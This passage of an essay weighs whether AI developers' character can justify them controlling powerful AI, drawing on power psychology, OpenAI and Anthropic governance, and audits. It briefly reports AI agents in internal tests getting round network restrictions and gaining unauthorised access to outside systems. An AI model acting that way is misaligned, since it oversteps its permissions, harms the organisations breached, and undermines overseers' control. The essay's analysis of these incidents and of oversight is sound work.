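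If these results hold, power made decent people behave better. DeCelles and her colleagues attributed this to moral awareness. Feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity think more about the ethics of what they were doing, and people with a weak one think less. But splitting 102 students by both essay and moral identity leaves only about 25 in each group, and remembering power for a few minutes is very different from having it. Researchers have also questioned whether the memory exercise works reliably. In four experiments, Galinsky and colleagues found that its effects shrank or reversed when people struggled to recall having power, which they offered as one explanation for failed replications. SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, describes later experiments that did not repeat the original study but do support the general idea. In these, power led people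 to cheat less when their first thoughts about cheating were unfavourable.

Bendahan and colleagues gave people actual power over money. In their first experiment, they randomly made 162 of 478 business students in Switzerland leaders. Each leader anonymously chose how to pay themselves and either one or three followers in the same room. A leader could leave the payments alone, make them more equal at a small cost to themselves, or gain 50 points by taking a total of 60 from their followers. Some leaders could also gain 150 points by taking 180. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose a harmful option.

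| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, students first said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the harmful option, and the researchers told everyone the results. They then appointed 168 leaders, each of whom made 15 decisions in three stages. The 72 leaders randomly assigned high power gained two extra followers in the second stage and the more harmful option in the third. Among leaders who had not originally endorsed taking from followers, 47% of those with low power never did so in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with high power.

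The students had also completed a personality questionnaire weeks earlier. Those who scored higher on honesty behaved better at the start, but power worsened honest and dishonest leaders' behaviour by similar amounts. This counts against premise 3, because honesty is a trait a careful outsider would look for. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with more testosterone.

It isn't clear that power changed these students' characters. In the second experiment, the effect of extra followers alone just missed statistical significance. Most of the deterioration came when leaders got an option that tripled what they could gain. The harm was also spread across more followers, so each lost 20 points instead of the 60 a single follower would have lost. The leaders may have behaved worse because the temptation was bigger and the victims less visible. But that explanation gives little reason to trust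 a group for its character, because control of powerful AI could also bring enormous temptations and harms spread thinly over millions of people. If people behaved well only because they had too little to gain from behaving badly, their record is weak evidence of how they would use powerful AI.

A later experiment, described in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, tested the same two kinds of power and gives partial support. The participants were 445 business undergraduates, according to an article of the same name from CEIBS, a business school. Having more options again led to more selfish choices. Having more followers made leaders' moral reasoning less principled, but the evidence that this in turn made them more selfish was only suggestive.

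CEIBS also reports earlier findings that people with more power tended to switch from judging by rules to judging by outcomes when the switch would benefit them. This is especially worrying for a group whose members already judge most things by outcomes, because the change would be smaller for them and they might not notice that it was convenient.

### When power brings out character that was already there

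These experiments are small, and their results conflict on whether good character protects people. The largest review, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025), combines 1,712 results from 813 samples, with 269,534 participants. It tests the theory that power draws people's attention to rewards and frees them to act, while a lack of power draws their attention to threats and makes them cautious. The results support the theory, and emotion seems to explain more of power's effect on behaviour than thought does.

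*Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) describes a review, led by Tyler Sabey, that links power to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. Sabey compares power to caffeine, which "enhances or ignites what would normally be there", and advises companies to choose the right people or train them well before giving them power. An earlier review, *Interpersonal Power* (2013), similarly suggested that power frees people to express themselves, so individual differences may determine whether the results are good.

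The idea that power magnifies character is the best psychological support for premise 3. If it is true, power should make a kind person more effectively kind, and it makes sense to look hard for kind people. However, a mistake in choosing them would also do more harm, since power would magnify an impostor's character too. The argument would then depend even more heavily on premise 5.

Other reviews give a less even picture. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples and found that people with more power behaved more unethically, while people with more status, meaning respect from others, behaved less unethically. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results on whether temporarily feeling powerful makes people more helpful or generous, and found no significant effect overall. These findings are compatible, because power could increase wrongdoing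 without reducing average kindness if it made some people kinder and others less kind.

Holding power may also leave people more restrained than feeling powerful does. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, reviewed 245 samples and found that the feeling explained behaviour better than the position did. Once the feeling was accounted for, a powerful position was associated with more restraint. Perhaps real responsibilities make people careful, in which case experiments that create only the feeling could exaggerate the danger of power.

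There are good reasons to be cautious about all of this research. Some of the best-known findings on privilege and bad behaviour have not held up. For example, Bendahan and colleagues cited a 2012 study by the psychologist Paul Piff and others as evidence that people of higher status behave less ethically. *Social status and unethical behavior* reports two large repeats of that study's field experiments, both following plans registered in advance, and neither found that people of higher socioeconomic status behaved worse. Almost all the laboratory work also concerns small sums and short periods, so it can't show what decades of control over powerful AI would do to anyone.

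Power seems most likely to bring out good character when people see their choice as a moral one and have little to gain by choosing badly, as in DeCelles's lottery. It seems most likely to corrupt when the gains are large, the choice comes up repeatedly and nobody can identify the person who makes it. Control of a powerful AI would bring large gains and repeated choices. The more secretive the project was, the harder it would be for outsiders to see who made those choices.

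Power can also damage people's judgement without making them less kind. Bendahan and colleagues cite experiments in which people with power ignored advice, became overconfident and were worse at seeing another person's point of view. Many such experiments, however, only asked people to imagine or remember having power. A leader who still cared about everyone but had stopped listening to warnings could release a dangerous system.

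### Ordinary decency among equals

Some people who worry about a single dominant AI project compare it to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. The Ring gives its owner enough power to rule the world, and it corrupts even those who want to use it for good, so several of the wisest characters refuse to take it. The comparison rests on an argument about why most people behave decently. It does not depend on magic, and nothing about AI is evil in the way the Ring is.

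People usually live among others with roughly as much power as they have. They need their neighbours' help and their colleagues' cooperation. This dependence leads them to behave in ways others can live with, and over time it influences what they want as well as what they do. Someone who gains overwhelming power no longer needs anyone's goodwill. Without that need, their decency may fade, even if they never decide to become worse. The same could happen to an organisation.

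If this is right, a person's record among equals is poor evidence of how they would behave if they had none. An outsider could judge their present character perfectly and still be wrong about their future conduct. Good intentions would not offer much protection either, because people who mean well rarely imagine themselves abusing power, and they may excuse terrible acts as the safer option.

Those who make this comparison acknowledge that it is one-sided. Splitting AI development among many projects could make it harder for them to agree on safety standards, and a single project might be the best choice available. Their account of how power corrupts is also a hypothesis that existing experiments test only indirectly.

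The most relevant test compares how generous people are when others can see them and when they can't. Zhu and colleagues found that when other people could see the behaviour, participants who felt powerful were 0.75 standard deviations more generous or helpful than those who felt powerless. When nobody could see, they were 0.37 standard deviations less generous or helpful, though the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. One would expect this pattern if powerful people behave well largely because they care what others think of them.

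But this finding is fragile. Only 10 of the 106 results concerned visible behaviour and 13 concerned hidden behaviour, while the other 83 did not specify. Four of the ten visible results, including the three largest, appear to form two pairs. Each pair has one published and one unpublished result, with identical sample sizes and proportions of women, so the same two experiments may have been counted twice. The simple average of the other six is still about 0.6, so the pattern remains without them. These experiments also varied only whether others could see the behaviour, and the participants did not depend on the observers for anything.

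Zhang and Wei's finding about status also fits the argument. Others can withdraw respect, so people who have it must keep earning it, whereas someone with enough power can manage without it.

One objection to the argument is that some people behave well without pressure. Anonymous kidney donors give to someone who may never be able to repay them. In Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, nobody could punish or even identify a leader, yet 19% of the high-power leaders kept to their original standard throughout the last two stages. So some people stay decent when they have no equals, at least for an hour and with modest sums at stake. Premise 3 could be true of them, but outsiders would have to identify them before handing over power, and people who live among equals have many reasons to behave just as well.

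Equals can also have a bad influence. If everyone in a small circle believes that only they can save the world, they may push one another towards seizing control. And people close to a powerful leader are not his equals if they depend on him for their jobs. The staff who quit Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm in 2018 could not stop him, and those who stayed were probably less likely to object to what he did next.

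Powerful AI would make this problem worse than it has been with past rulers. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and has to keep enough of them content. If AI systems could do all that work, whoever controlled them would need hardly anyone. Having several competing AI projects would preserve some mutual dependence, as long as they did not collude.

### When good leaders leave

Even a leader who resisted every temptation would eventually die, retire or lose the job, and their good character may not restrain their successor. For much of the second century, Roman emperors adopted capable men as their heirs. Marcus Aurelius came to power this way, and many people still admire him as a conscientious ruler. But he left the empire to his son Commodus, who ruled so erratically that members of his own court had him killed in 192.

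A new leader is not the only danger. Investors might force a change of direction, a rival might win a struggle inside the organisation, or the same leader might slowly become worse. Suppose, as an illustration, that all these risks together give a good leadership a 3% chance each year of turning bad. The chance that it stays good for 25 years is

0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.47.

A leadership with a 3% chance of turning bad each year is slightly more likely than not to do so within 25 years. To have a 90% chance of staying good that long, its yearly risk would have to be only about 0.4%. Nobody could measure a risk that small by studying the leaders' characters.

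The calculation assumes the same risk every year, but the risk probably jumps at each handover. Later leaders may also be less trustworthy than the founders, because they will have competed for the job when everyone knew how much power it carried.

It also assumes that a bad turn is permanent. Suppose instead that people outside the leadership have a 25% chance each year of replacing a bad leadership with a good one. After 25 years, the chance that a bad leadership is in charge falls from 53% to about 11%. Without replacement, leaders would have to be between six and seven times less likely to turn bad each year to get the same result. A fairly ordinary leadership that others can remove may therefore be safer than an exceptional one that they can't, as long as a bad leadership does not use the AI to prevent its removal.

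The founders might try to avoid the problem by instructing their AI to follow their values after they are gone. If this worked, no successor could betray those values, but nobody could correct the founders' mistakes either. Everyone would be relying permanently on how outsiders had judged the founders' character before the founders held much power.

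## Whether good members make a trustworthy organisation

An organisation's decisions result from many people's choices, and each person chooses with only part of the information and under outside pressure. A leader can therefore stay honest for 25 years and still run an organisation that does things she would never do alone. This counts against premise 4 of the argument from character, which is that good members will produce good decisions by the organisation.

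### How decent people reach bad decisions together

Competition can cause this even if nobody cares about money. Imagine two AI companies whose leaders want only to prevent a catastrophe. Each company believes that it is the more careful of the two, and estimates the chance of catastrophe like this:

| | The rival goes slowly | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We go slowly | 10% | 25% |
| We race | 8% | 20% |

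If the rival goes slowly, racing looks slightly safer to each company, because it trusts itself and would be sure to finish first. Racing also looks safer if the rival races. So both companies race and accept a 20% risk, although they could have halved it by going slowly together. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how leaders' faith in their own company can help cause the problem. If each company thought racing alone carried a 12% risk, it would prefer to go slowly as long as the other did, and an agreement that both could verify would probably hold.

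Rosenbacke and colleagues think the real industry is in a similar position, with each company acting in presumed good faith and moving faster than any of them thinks wise. William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, draws on three years of safety work at OpenAI. He says a company is racing when its belief that the world is better off if it wins leads it to do something it would otherwise think harmful. He wants every such company to write down in advance the conditions under which it would stop. He has the Manhattan Project in mind. Joseph Rotblat resigned once it was clear that Hitler would not get an atomic bomb, but the project continued.

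Investors add to the pressure. Training frontier models costs more than the founders can afford, and investors usually expect a return. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of an ordinary American corporation. A director who gives up profit for the public's benefit therefore answers to the people who lose money by it, and staff who hold shares lose money too.

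Sharing responsibility among many people can weaken each person's sense of it. Suppose six people review a new model, and each would have a 70% chance of objecting to a dangerous flaw if solely responsible. If all six stayed that vigilant, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. But each knows that five others are looking and assumes that somebody would already have mentioned a serious problem. If this cuts each person's chance of objecting to 20%, the chance that nobody objects is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, which is only slightly below the 30% chance that a sole reviewer would stay silent.

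Even when nobody is reckless, something can go wrong because nobody connects the warning signs. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

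Loyalty makes objections rarer still. People who have worked hard together for years don't like to accuse one another of endangering the public. Those who object most strongly tend to leave, which makes it easier for the rest to agree.

Many people in AI also tell themselves that someone else would do the work anyway. An engineer thinks the company would replace her, and the company thinks a rival would overtake it. They may both be right, but holding back can still help. If a rival would reach the same dangerous capability three months later, a company that holds back gives everyone three more months to study the danger.

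Organisations can also behave better than their members would on their own. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop production, and nobody may punish them for it. An ordinary worker there has more power to prevent a mistake than a very conscientious one at a company where only the chief executive can stop anything. Both OpenAI and Anthropic tried to build structures to protect good intentions from commercial pressure.

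### OpenAI's board and the people who could overrule it

OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money, and gave its non-profit board control over it. According to OpenAI's published description, the board's duty was to the mission of building AGI that benefits humanity. Most directors could not own shares, and investors' returns were capped. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Formally, a majority of the six-person board could dismiss the chief executive without investors' approval.

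The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. OpenAI said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, he returned after five days of pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and the staff, many of whom held valuable shares. Most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

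In their letter, the staff complained that directors had told them allowing the company to be destroyed would be "consistent with the mission". The directors may have been right, since the mission was to benefit humanity and OpenAI was only a means to that. But a board that is willing to destroy a company can't do so if the staff and the main investor can rebuild it elsewhere.

The staff weren't necessarily greedy. Some had money at stake, but they could also have believed that the board was wrong, felt loyal to their colleagues, or feared that the project would end up inside Microsoft with no non-profit above it. The board had given them little reason to take its side. If the directors had made a mistake, the staff were a useful check on them. Either way, the directors had much less power in practice than on paper, and an outsider who had relied on the formal structure would have been badly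 misled.

The new board hired a law firm to review the episode. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, the reviewers traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't easily judge the evidence.

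Saunders also saw problems inside OpenAI as it drafted its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities. The draft did not say whether the company would release a system at its highest risk level, "Critical". A senior executive asked whether Saunders couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others argued against releasing such systems, and OpenAI promised not to release systems at the two highest levels unless it could first reduce the risk. Saunders gives the company credit for that promise. But the chief executive still made the main decision and could overrule the internal group that advised on safety.

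Saunders said that many or all of the people who spoke up in that discussion later left. When he left, OpenAI asked him for a promise not to criticise it, like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign. Saunders noticed that, under such agreements, members of the safety group could object to a decision, lose their jobs and then be unable to tell the public or the government why.

### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

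By late 2024, OpenAI wanted a more conventional structure. It said in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors on this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Its first plan would have ended the non-profit's control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced that the non-profit would keep control.

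The company completed the change that October. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against the shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a stake then worth $130 billion, as SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reports. The change also removed the cap on investors' returns.

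A defender of premise 4 can say that OpenAI kept its mission at the top of its structure and gave a charity enormous resources. But the attorneys general deserve much of the credit for the charity's continued control of the company, because OpenAI had proposed to end that control and they could have gone to court. The arrangement may not be final. One legal scholar told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should its structure make it hard to list its shares at a reasonable price.

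Musk sued in 2024 to enforce the founding promises, arguing that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business that enriched them, and that Microsoft had helped. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that he sought $150 billion, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. The limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. SFist reports that a separate antitrust question remained open. Musk said he would appeal.

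OpenAI's lawyer called Musk's lawsuit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk did own a rival AI company by then. His motives don't affect whether OpenAI broke its promises, but the court never decided that question. If a billionaire who helped found the company couldn't get an answer, other people who give money to a company because of its founders' ideals may struggle to get one too.

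### Anthropic's trust

During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. According to Time, he told them it could not. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, and had given the Long-Term Benefit Trust an unusual power.

The trust holds a special class of shares that pay nothing but let it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority. Its five trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic explained that directors would then answer to the trust as well as to stockholders, which would give them a reason to protect the public when the risks were extreme. It did not expect the trustees to interfere in everyday business.

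Anthropic's directors chose the first trustees after a year-long search for people with "thoughtfulness, strong character" and an understanding of AI. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust lets outsiders rely less on the directors' character, but they have to rely on the trustees' character instead.

A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct it if the design turned out badly. The lawyers who helped design it make the same point in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that the company had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything stockholders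 disliked. The complaint was fair, because how hard it is to override the trust depends on the size of the supermajority and on who owns the shares.

Anthropic kept its promise about the board. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that directors appointed by the trust became a majority on 14 April 2026, ahead of the 2027 deadline. But that majority has never disagreed with the company's leaders in public, so outsiders have little evidence of what would happen if it did. OpenAI's board seemed powerful until November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman and he was reinstated within days. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat an authority to stop something as only a claim until somebody has used it or tested it in front of independent observers.

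### A dropped promise and some real pauses

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, promising to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a new version, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped the promise. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, and would instead publish safety plans and regular reports on the risks.

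Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while careless ones carried on. This may well be right, but it is also the reasoning in the table above, and the company knew about its competitors when it made the original promise. A promise to pause is most useful when a rival is close behind, because that is when a developer has the most to lose by pausing. Outsiders who had relied on the promise as evidence of Anthropic's integrity learned that the company could withdraw it on its own, for reasons its staff might sincerely find convincing.

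However, Anthropic did stop some work later that year. After OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests. It found and publicly reported three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted cybersecurity tests with outside partners and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A company that cared only about its reputation might have searched less thoroughly or kept its findings private.

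OpenAI paused more of its work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped part of its training of new models for two weeks, and in September Reuters reported that the company had shelved the public release of a new model after internal safety tests. OpenAI's incident was also more serious, so it had more reason to stop. Still, someone who ranked the two companies by their reputation for caring about safety would probably have predicted that OpenAI would pause less.

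These pauses are better evidence than any policy document, because each company gave up time in a race it was afraid to lose. But both paused after something had gone wrong, and each decided for itself when to resume.

### A listed company that its founders control

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became a listed company. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion, and its first-day share price valued the company at about $2 trillion. Public shareholders can put commercial pressure on a company, and Anthropic designed its voting rules to resist that pressure.

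Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four. A partner company that owns shares, such as a chip supplier, has almost no vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the prospectus as calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The prospectus thus offers the founders' character as a reason for these seven people to hold a share of the votes far larger than the roughly 10% of the company they own.

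The founders' power has some limits. A founder loses a place in the group by quitting, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, and the special share starts to expire when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. The trust's directors can also dismiss the chief executive, although NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot do this directly. But the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from some of Nasdaq's rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations. She also chairs the board, and her brother is the chief executive.

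In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If he is right, a clash between the trust and Dario Amodei could end much as OpenAI's did, with the staff deciding the outcome. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members now include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. One of the first trustees, Paul Christiano, had founded an AI safety research organisation.

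A company that keeps control away from shareholders still needs money. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in commitments to buy computing power, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, which is $67.2 billion a year. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so the company has to keep growing quickly to pay for them, and a long pause would make that harder.

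The founders' shares were worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price. Giving away the 80% they have pledged would still leave them about $30 billion, or more than $4 billion each on average. Even a founder who sincerely plans to spend the pledged money on saving lives has an altruistic reason to want Anthropic's share price to rise, because a fall would leave less to give.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He argued that the new money made this easier. He has a point, because shareholders can sell their shares to someone else but cannot ask Anthropic for the money back. The prospectus also warns investors that the company may give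 up profitable opportunities for the public's benefit, and lists some it has already given up, such as making image and video generators. Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities.

But Mowshowitz reads the same prospectus as a sign that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. The company also tells investors that it could lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up AI development. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* describes a related warning that the company's models might develop faster than its safety measures. Amodei's promise and this business plan can both be honest, but they will conflict when a model is profitable, its safety is uncertain and a rival is three months behind.

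Listing shares on a stock exchange does add one outside check. Anthropic had to describe its risks, which take up 93 pages of a 335-page document, and investors can sue if the document is misleading. This protects people who buy the shares, but someone who owns no shares and is harmed by an AI system has to rely on other laws.

### Hume's knaves, and what distrust can cost

Neither company found a structure that made outside restraint unnecessary. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the philosopher David Hume advised anyone designing a constitution's checks to assume that every man is "a knave" who serves only his private interest. He knew that most people are better than this, and admitted it was strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact.

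Hume gave two reasons why groups can behave worse than their members would alone. First, people are less honest when they act for a party than in private, because the party approves of wrongs done on its behalf, while cheating for themselves would lose them the respect of those around them. They also soon learn to ignore the party's opponents. Second, an assembly follows its majority, so if self-interest sways just over half the members, such as four on a board of seven, the whole body acts as if everyone were selfish.

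His first observation fits AI companies uncomfortably well. An employee who hid a safety problem to win a bonus would be ashamed if her colleagues found out, but they might thank her for playing it down to keep their company ahead of a rival they thought was worse.

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and Alan Hamlin (1995), in *Economizing on Virtue*, treat good character as real but scarce. Rules and incentives can reduce how much of it an institution needs, and the institution can select virtuous people for the positions where virtue does the most good. This position is more attractive than assuming that everyone is a knave, because it still makes use of people with good character. For example, an AI company could have a fixed rule about when to stop a test, which even a selfish employee could follow. It could then give its most trustworthy people the decisions that no rule can fully cover,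 such as whether a strange result is a minor fault or a warning.

Bruno Frey, another economist, objected that laws based on distrust can destroy civic virtue. In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), he argued that people who obey the law out of duty may stop caring about obeying it when it treats them as cheats. He found less tax evasion in Swiss cantons where citizens had more direct say in government, and suggested that people who are trusted act in a trustworthy way. In a related study, he and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby. About 51% said yes, but only about 25% did when the researchers added an offer of compensation, perhaps because residents then saw accepting it as a deal rather than a civic duty.

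That study is about payment, though, and supervision may work differently. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested control more directly in 2006 by letting some participants in an experiment force a partner to give them a minimum amount. Most partners gave less when controlled than when trusted. But when Anthony Ziegelmeyer and two colleagues repeated the experiment four times, they mostly found much smaller effects.

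Whether Hume or Frey gives the better advice depends partly on how common knaves are. Suppose that without checks, a well-meaning leadership has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a knavish one a 50% chance. Strict checks reduce the knaves' figure to 20%. They also offend the well-meaning, who become less careful, so their figure doubles to 4%. If 10% of leaderships are knaves, the average risk without checks is

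0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%,

and with checks it is

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%.

If only 2% are knaves, the checks raise the average risk from about 3.0% to 4.3%. With these invented numbers, the checks are worth having when more than about 6% of leaderships are knaves. Competition for control of powerful AI favours people who badly want power, so putting the share below 6% would take unusual confidence.

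Frey's objection is still useful for deciding what the checks should look like. Engineers might resent an inspector who treats every mistake as a crime, and start hiding their mistakes. They would have less reason to resent one who checks every company by the same rules and protects people who report problems. Airline pilots, for example, don't usually feel insulted by having to use a checklist.

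### Evaluators, an accord and an audit law

The permanent, employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to outside evaluators in September 2026 would help most with premise 5. Outsiders usually judge a company by its finished products and published reports, after it has made most of the important choices. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which incidents to class as minor. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, similarly complain that regulators concentrate on the later stages of an AI system's life, when earlier design choices are hard to undo. An evaluator working inside the company could see those choices while the company can still change them.

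Evaluators could also reduce the pressure to race. Each company in the table above needed a way to confirm that the other was going slowly, and evaluators at both could provide it. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites, although neither thought well of the other's character.

But if evaluators can only inspect and warn, the company still makes the final decision. It can also discourage bad news if it can choose the evaluators, pay them or end their access. Hume's point about parties applies to evaluators too, since someone who works alongside the same engineers for two years may come to feel like one of them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require that evaluators not be paid by the company or answer to it, even when they work on its premises. They also want the company to name the person who can stop a system and to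 show that the stop has worked.

The White House accord covers more companies. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Nobody can enforce it in court, and Trump called it "morally binding".

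A moral bond matters to people with integrity, and executives who break a public promise to a president may face other consequences. Signing also makes it easier for a board to justify safety spending to shareholders. But the accord would least restrain a knave, the kind of person Hume wanted checks for. It also depends on how much the president overseeing it cares about safety, and on whether he would apply it to a company he likes.

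Illinois has a law that makes audits a legal duty rather than a promise. A company that finds an audit inconvenient can't cancel this duty the way Anthropic cancelled its promise to pause, and a careful company no longer has to worry that rivals will save money by skipping audits. The law is therefore a better answer to competition than the accord. The public also doesn't need to know whether a company's leaders would have agreed to an audit voluntarily.

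Requiring an audit by law does not guarantee a good one. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company followed its own safety plan, but judging whether the plan was adequate takes more skill, and many people with that skill work for the companies or hope to. A single state also has limited power over a company that trains its models elsewhere. And audits mostly review what a company has already done, which is too late if the decision can't be reversed.

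### Why checks need honest people

Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, checked its accounts. Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work in 2000, which gave Andersen a strong reason to keep its client happy. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and its staff destroyed documents when they faced an investigation.

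A second auditor could watch the first, but then someone would have to watch the second. James Madison, one of the main designers of the US constitution and its separation of powers, saw that this chain has to end somewhere. He told Virginia's ratifying convention in 1788 that if the people had no virtue, "no theoretical checks" could make them secure.

Checks can still make an organisation much more reliable than its individual members. Suppose that each of three inspectors has a 60% chance of noticing a dangerous decision and reporting it. If they work independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%. But if the same company chooses all three, or they all belong to the same small community and share its assumptions, they will tend to miss the same things, and three inspectors may be little better than one.

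This demands much less of people's character than premise 4 does. If an organisation's safety depends on its leaders, they must be good in every important decision. A well-designed set of checks needs at least one honest person in the right place, whose report gets out and reaches others who can act on it. At Enron, vice-president Sherron Watkins warned the chairman about the accounts months before the collapse, but she did so privately and he kept reassuring investors. Under OpenAI's old exit agreements, a member of the safety group who lost a dispute over a dangerous model could have had to choose between staying silent and losing millions of dollars.

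## Whether better character would give a right to control

Suppose an AI company's members are kinder and wiser than anyone else who might control powerful AI, power doesn't change them, their good intentions lead to good decisions, and outsiders can confirm all this. Premise 6, that such a group may hold control, would still need its own argument, because being good at making decisions doesn't usually give anyone a right to make them for other people.

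Philosophers have argued since ancient Greece about whether better character gives anyone a right to power, mostly with governments in mind. They call rule by those who know more or judge better "epistocracy".

### Three arguments for rule by the better judge

In the *Republic* (about 375 BC), Plato compares a badly run city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm. None of them has learned to navigate, and they dismiss the one trained navigator as a useless stargazer. Passengers who wanted to reach their destination would let him steer. Plato thought citizens should likewise let philosophers rule, because philosophers know what is good for a city.

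Plato required more of rulers than intelligence. His future rulers would pass tests of character from childhood, study mathematics from 20 to 30 and philosophical argument for another five years, and then serve in lesser offices for 15 years before ruling at 50. They would live without private wealth or families of their own. He also thought the best-governed city is the one whose rulers are least eager to rule. In effect, he was trying to make premises 3 and 5 true, and no AI company has asked nearly as much of its leaders.

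A well-known objection to the ship comparison is that a navigator's expertise is in reaching a port the passengers have chosen. Plato would answer that philosophers also know the best destination. Even if some people do know it, the others on board may have reasons other than ignorance for wanting to go somewhere else.

John Stuart Mill offered a milder version in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wanted nearly every adult, including women, to have a vote, and educated people to have more than one. Occupation would serve as a rough guide, so a foreman would have more votes than a labourer, and anyone could earn extra votes by passing an examination. But the educated were never to have enough votes to outvote everyone else, so their better judgement would give them more influence but not control. In the same book, Mill rejected rule by even a perfectly wise and kind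 despot. He argued that people who never take part in decisions become passive and stop developing their own abilities.

Mill made an exception for peoples he considered too backward to govern themselves. He worked for the East India Company, a private company that governed much of India, for 35 years, and in 1858 he helped write its defence when Parliament was about to end its rule. A careful thinker who opposed despotism at home could still convince himself that millions of people elsewhere needed it. His example is some reason to distrust any judgement that other people are not ready to decide for themselves, especially when the person judging works for the company in charge.

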